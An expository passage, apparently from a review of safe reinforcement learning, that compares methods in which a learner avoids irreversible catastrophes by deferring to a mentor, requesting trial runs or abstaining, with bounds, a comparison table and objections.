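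A pessimistic learner of this kind explores very little, so it needs a mentor to show it better options. At each step, it samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers to the mentor if the mentor's value in that sample exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring approaches zero and that the learner's policy eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's. The policy can become better than the mentor's. For example, if heads earns 1, tails earns 0.5 and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the learner ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

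Their safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event $E$, imagine a second model that matches the real world until $E$ occurs and gives no reward ever after. No observation can rule this model out before $E$ happens, so a sufficiently pessimistic learner keeps taking it into account and avoids $E$. The probability that the learner never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

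$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E},$$

where $w_E$ is the second model's share of the learner's initial belief. If $w_E$ is 0.001, a $\beta$ of 0.99999 gives a probability of at least 99 per cent, while a $\beta$ of 0.99 gives no guarantee. The result covers catastrophes that nobody thought to describe, provided a computer with the resources assumed for the learner's models could detect them. It applies equally to good events that have never happened, which the learner will also leave to its mentor.

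Cohen and Hutter's method requires unusually little of the mentor, who only has to avoid causing the catastrophe when acting themselves. Someone who blocks a learner's actions has to recognise that an unfamiliar plan is dangerous. However, nobody can run the full method except with very simple sets of models, and the results about performance and deferring to the mentor hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes.

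Maillard and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, give the learner a different kind of help. It can specify a policy and request a trial run to see what happens. In a large class of environments with irreversible actions, a measure they call active regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, and the number of steps in these trial runs grows as $\log T$. Ignoring constants, that is about 1,000 and 14 for a million steps. Plaut and colleagues point out that the result also depends on roughly how bad an irreversible action can be, and that in the worst case both quantities grow in proportion to $T$. For high-risk states, somebody would also need a safe place to run the learner's policy, such as an accurate simulator.

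| | What the helper must be like | States | Can the learner surpass the mentor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | Follows a policy from a known, limited class, and their advice carries over to similar states | May be infinite | No, it learns only from the mentor's answers |
| Kosoy | Never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | Finite | Yes |
| Cohen and Hutter | Follows a policy the learner considers possible, and would not cause the catastrophe | No limit | Yes |
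| Maillard and colleagues | Can run the learner's policy and report the result | Grid worlds in the experiments | There is no mentor's policy to surpass |

### Objections and replies

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm needs to know how far each state is from the ones it has stored. In 2024 they argued that the learner does not need the encoding itself, only the distance to the nearest stored state, and that a detector of unfamiliar inputs could supply this. The 2026 paper, however, compares the requirement to a perfect detector and calls building one a major open problem. If the detector classifies a new dangerous state as familiar, the learner will not ask the expert for help, and the proof no longer applies.

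A second objection is that the mentor may not be safe. Regret against a mentor measures only how much worse the learner does than the mentor. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each step has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one in a million steps, and a learner with no regret could do just as badly. Plaut and colleagues answered in 2024 that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better to avoid the application. This is sensible advice, but it is hard to check whether a mentor is safe enough, because one who is safe when acting alone may not know what to do in a state that only the learner would reach.

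The mentor also has to be available and answer quickly. At ten steps a second, 100,000 queries in a million steps would mean one query every second on average. Drivers in the takeover studies needed more than a second just to react. In the model, the mentor answers before anything else happens, which fits a radiologist reading scans much better than a person supervising a moving car.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025), a later paper by one of the same researchers, removes the mentor. The learner chooses between following an existing policy and abstaining, which always earns 0. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well for the most familiar input, and rewards change only gradually with distance from that input. The learner follows the policy only within a trusted region around that input, and only where experience has not shown the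 policy to be harmful. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the learner's regret grows more slowly than $T$.

They also prove that caution cannot always prevent a large loss. Suppose every input in a million steps is a million units from the familiar one, and rewards can fall by 1 for each unit. Following the policy even once could lose 999,999 points, while always abstaining could forgo a million, and the learner cannot find out which is worse without following the policy. The method also works only if abstaining is safe, as it is for a system that can leave a scan unread but not for a car at motorway speed. Because the inputs are independent, no action can lead the learner into a dead end several steps later.

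Liaw and Plaut report that their regret bound for learning without a mentor also grows exponentially with the dimension. For learning with a mentor, Plaut and colleagues suggest starting with recorded data so that the learner does not have to cover the whole space with questions. That would probably remove many questions about ordinary states. But recordings of careful experts contain few states close to a catastrophe, so the learner would still have to ask about those while it was in danger.
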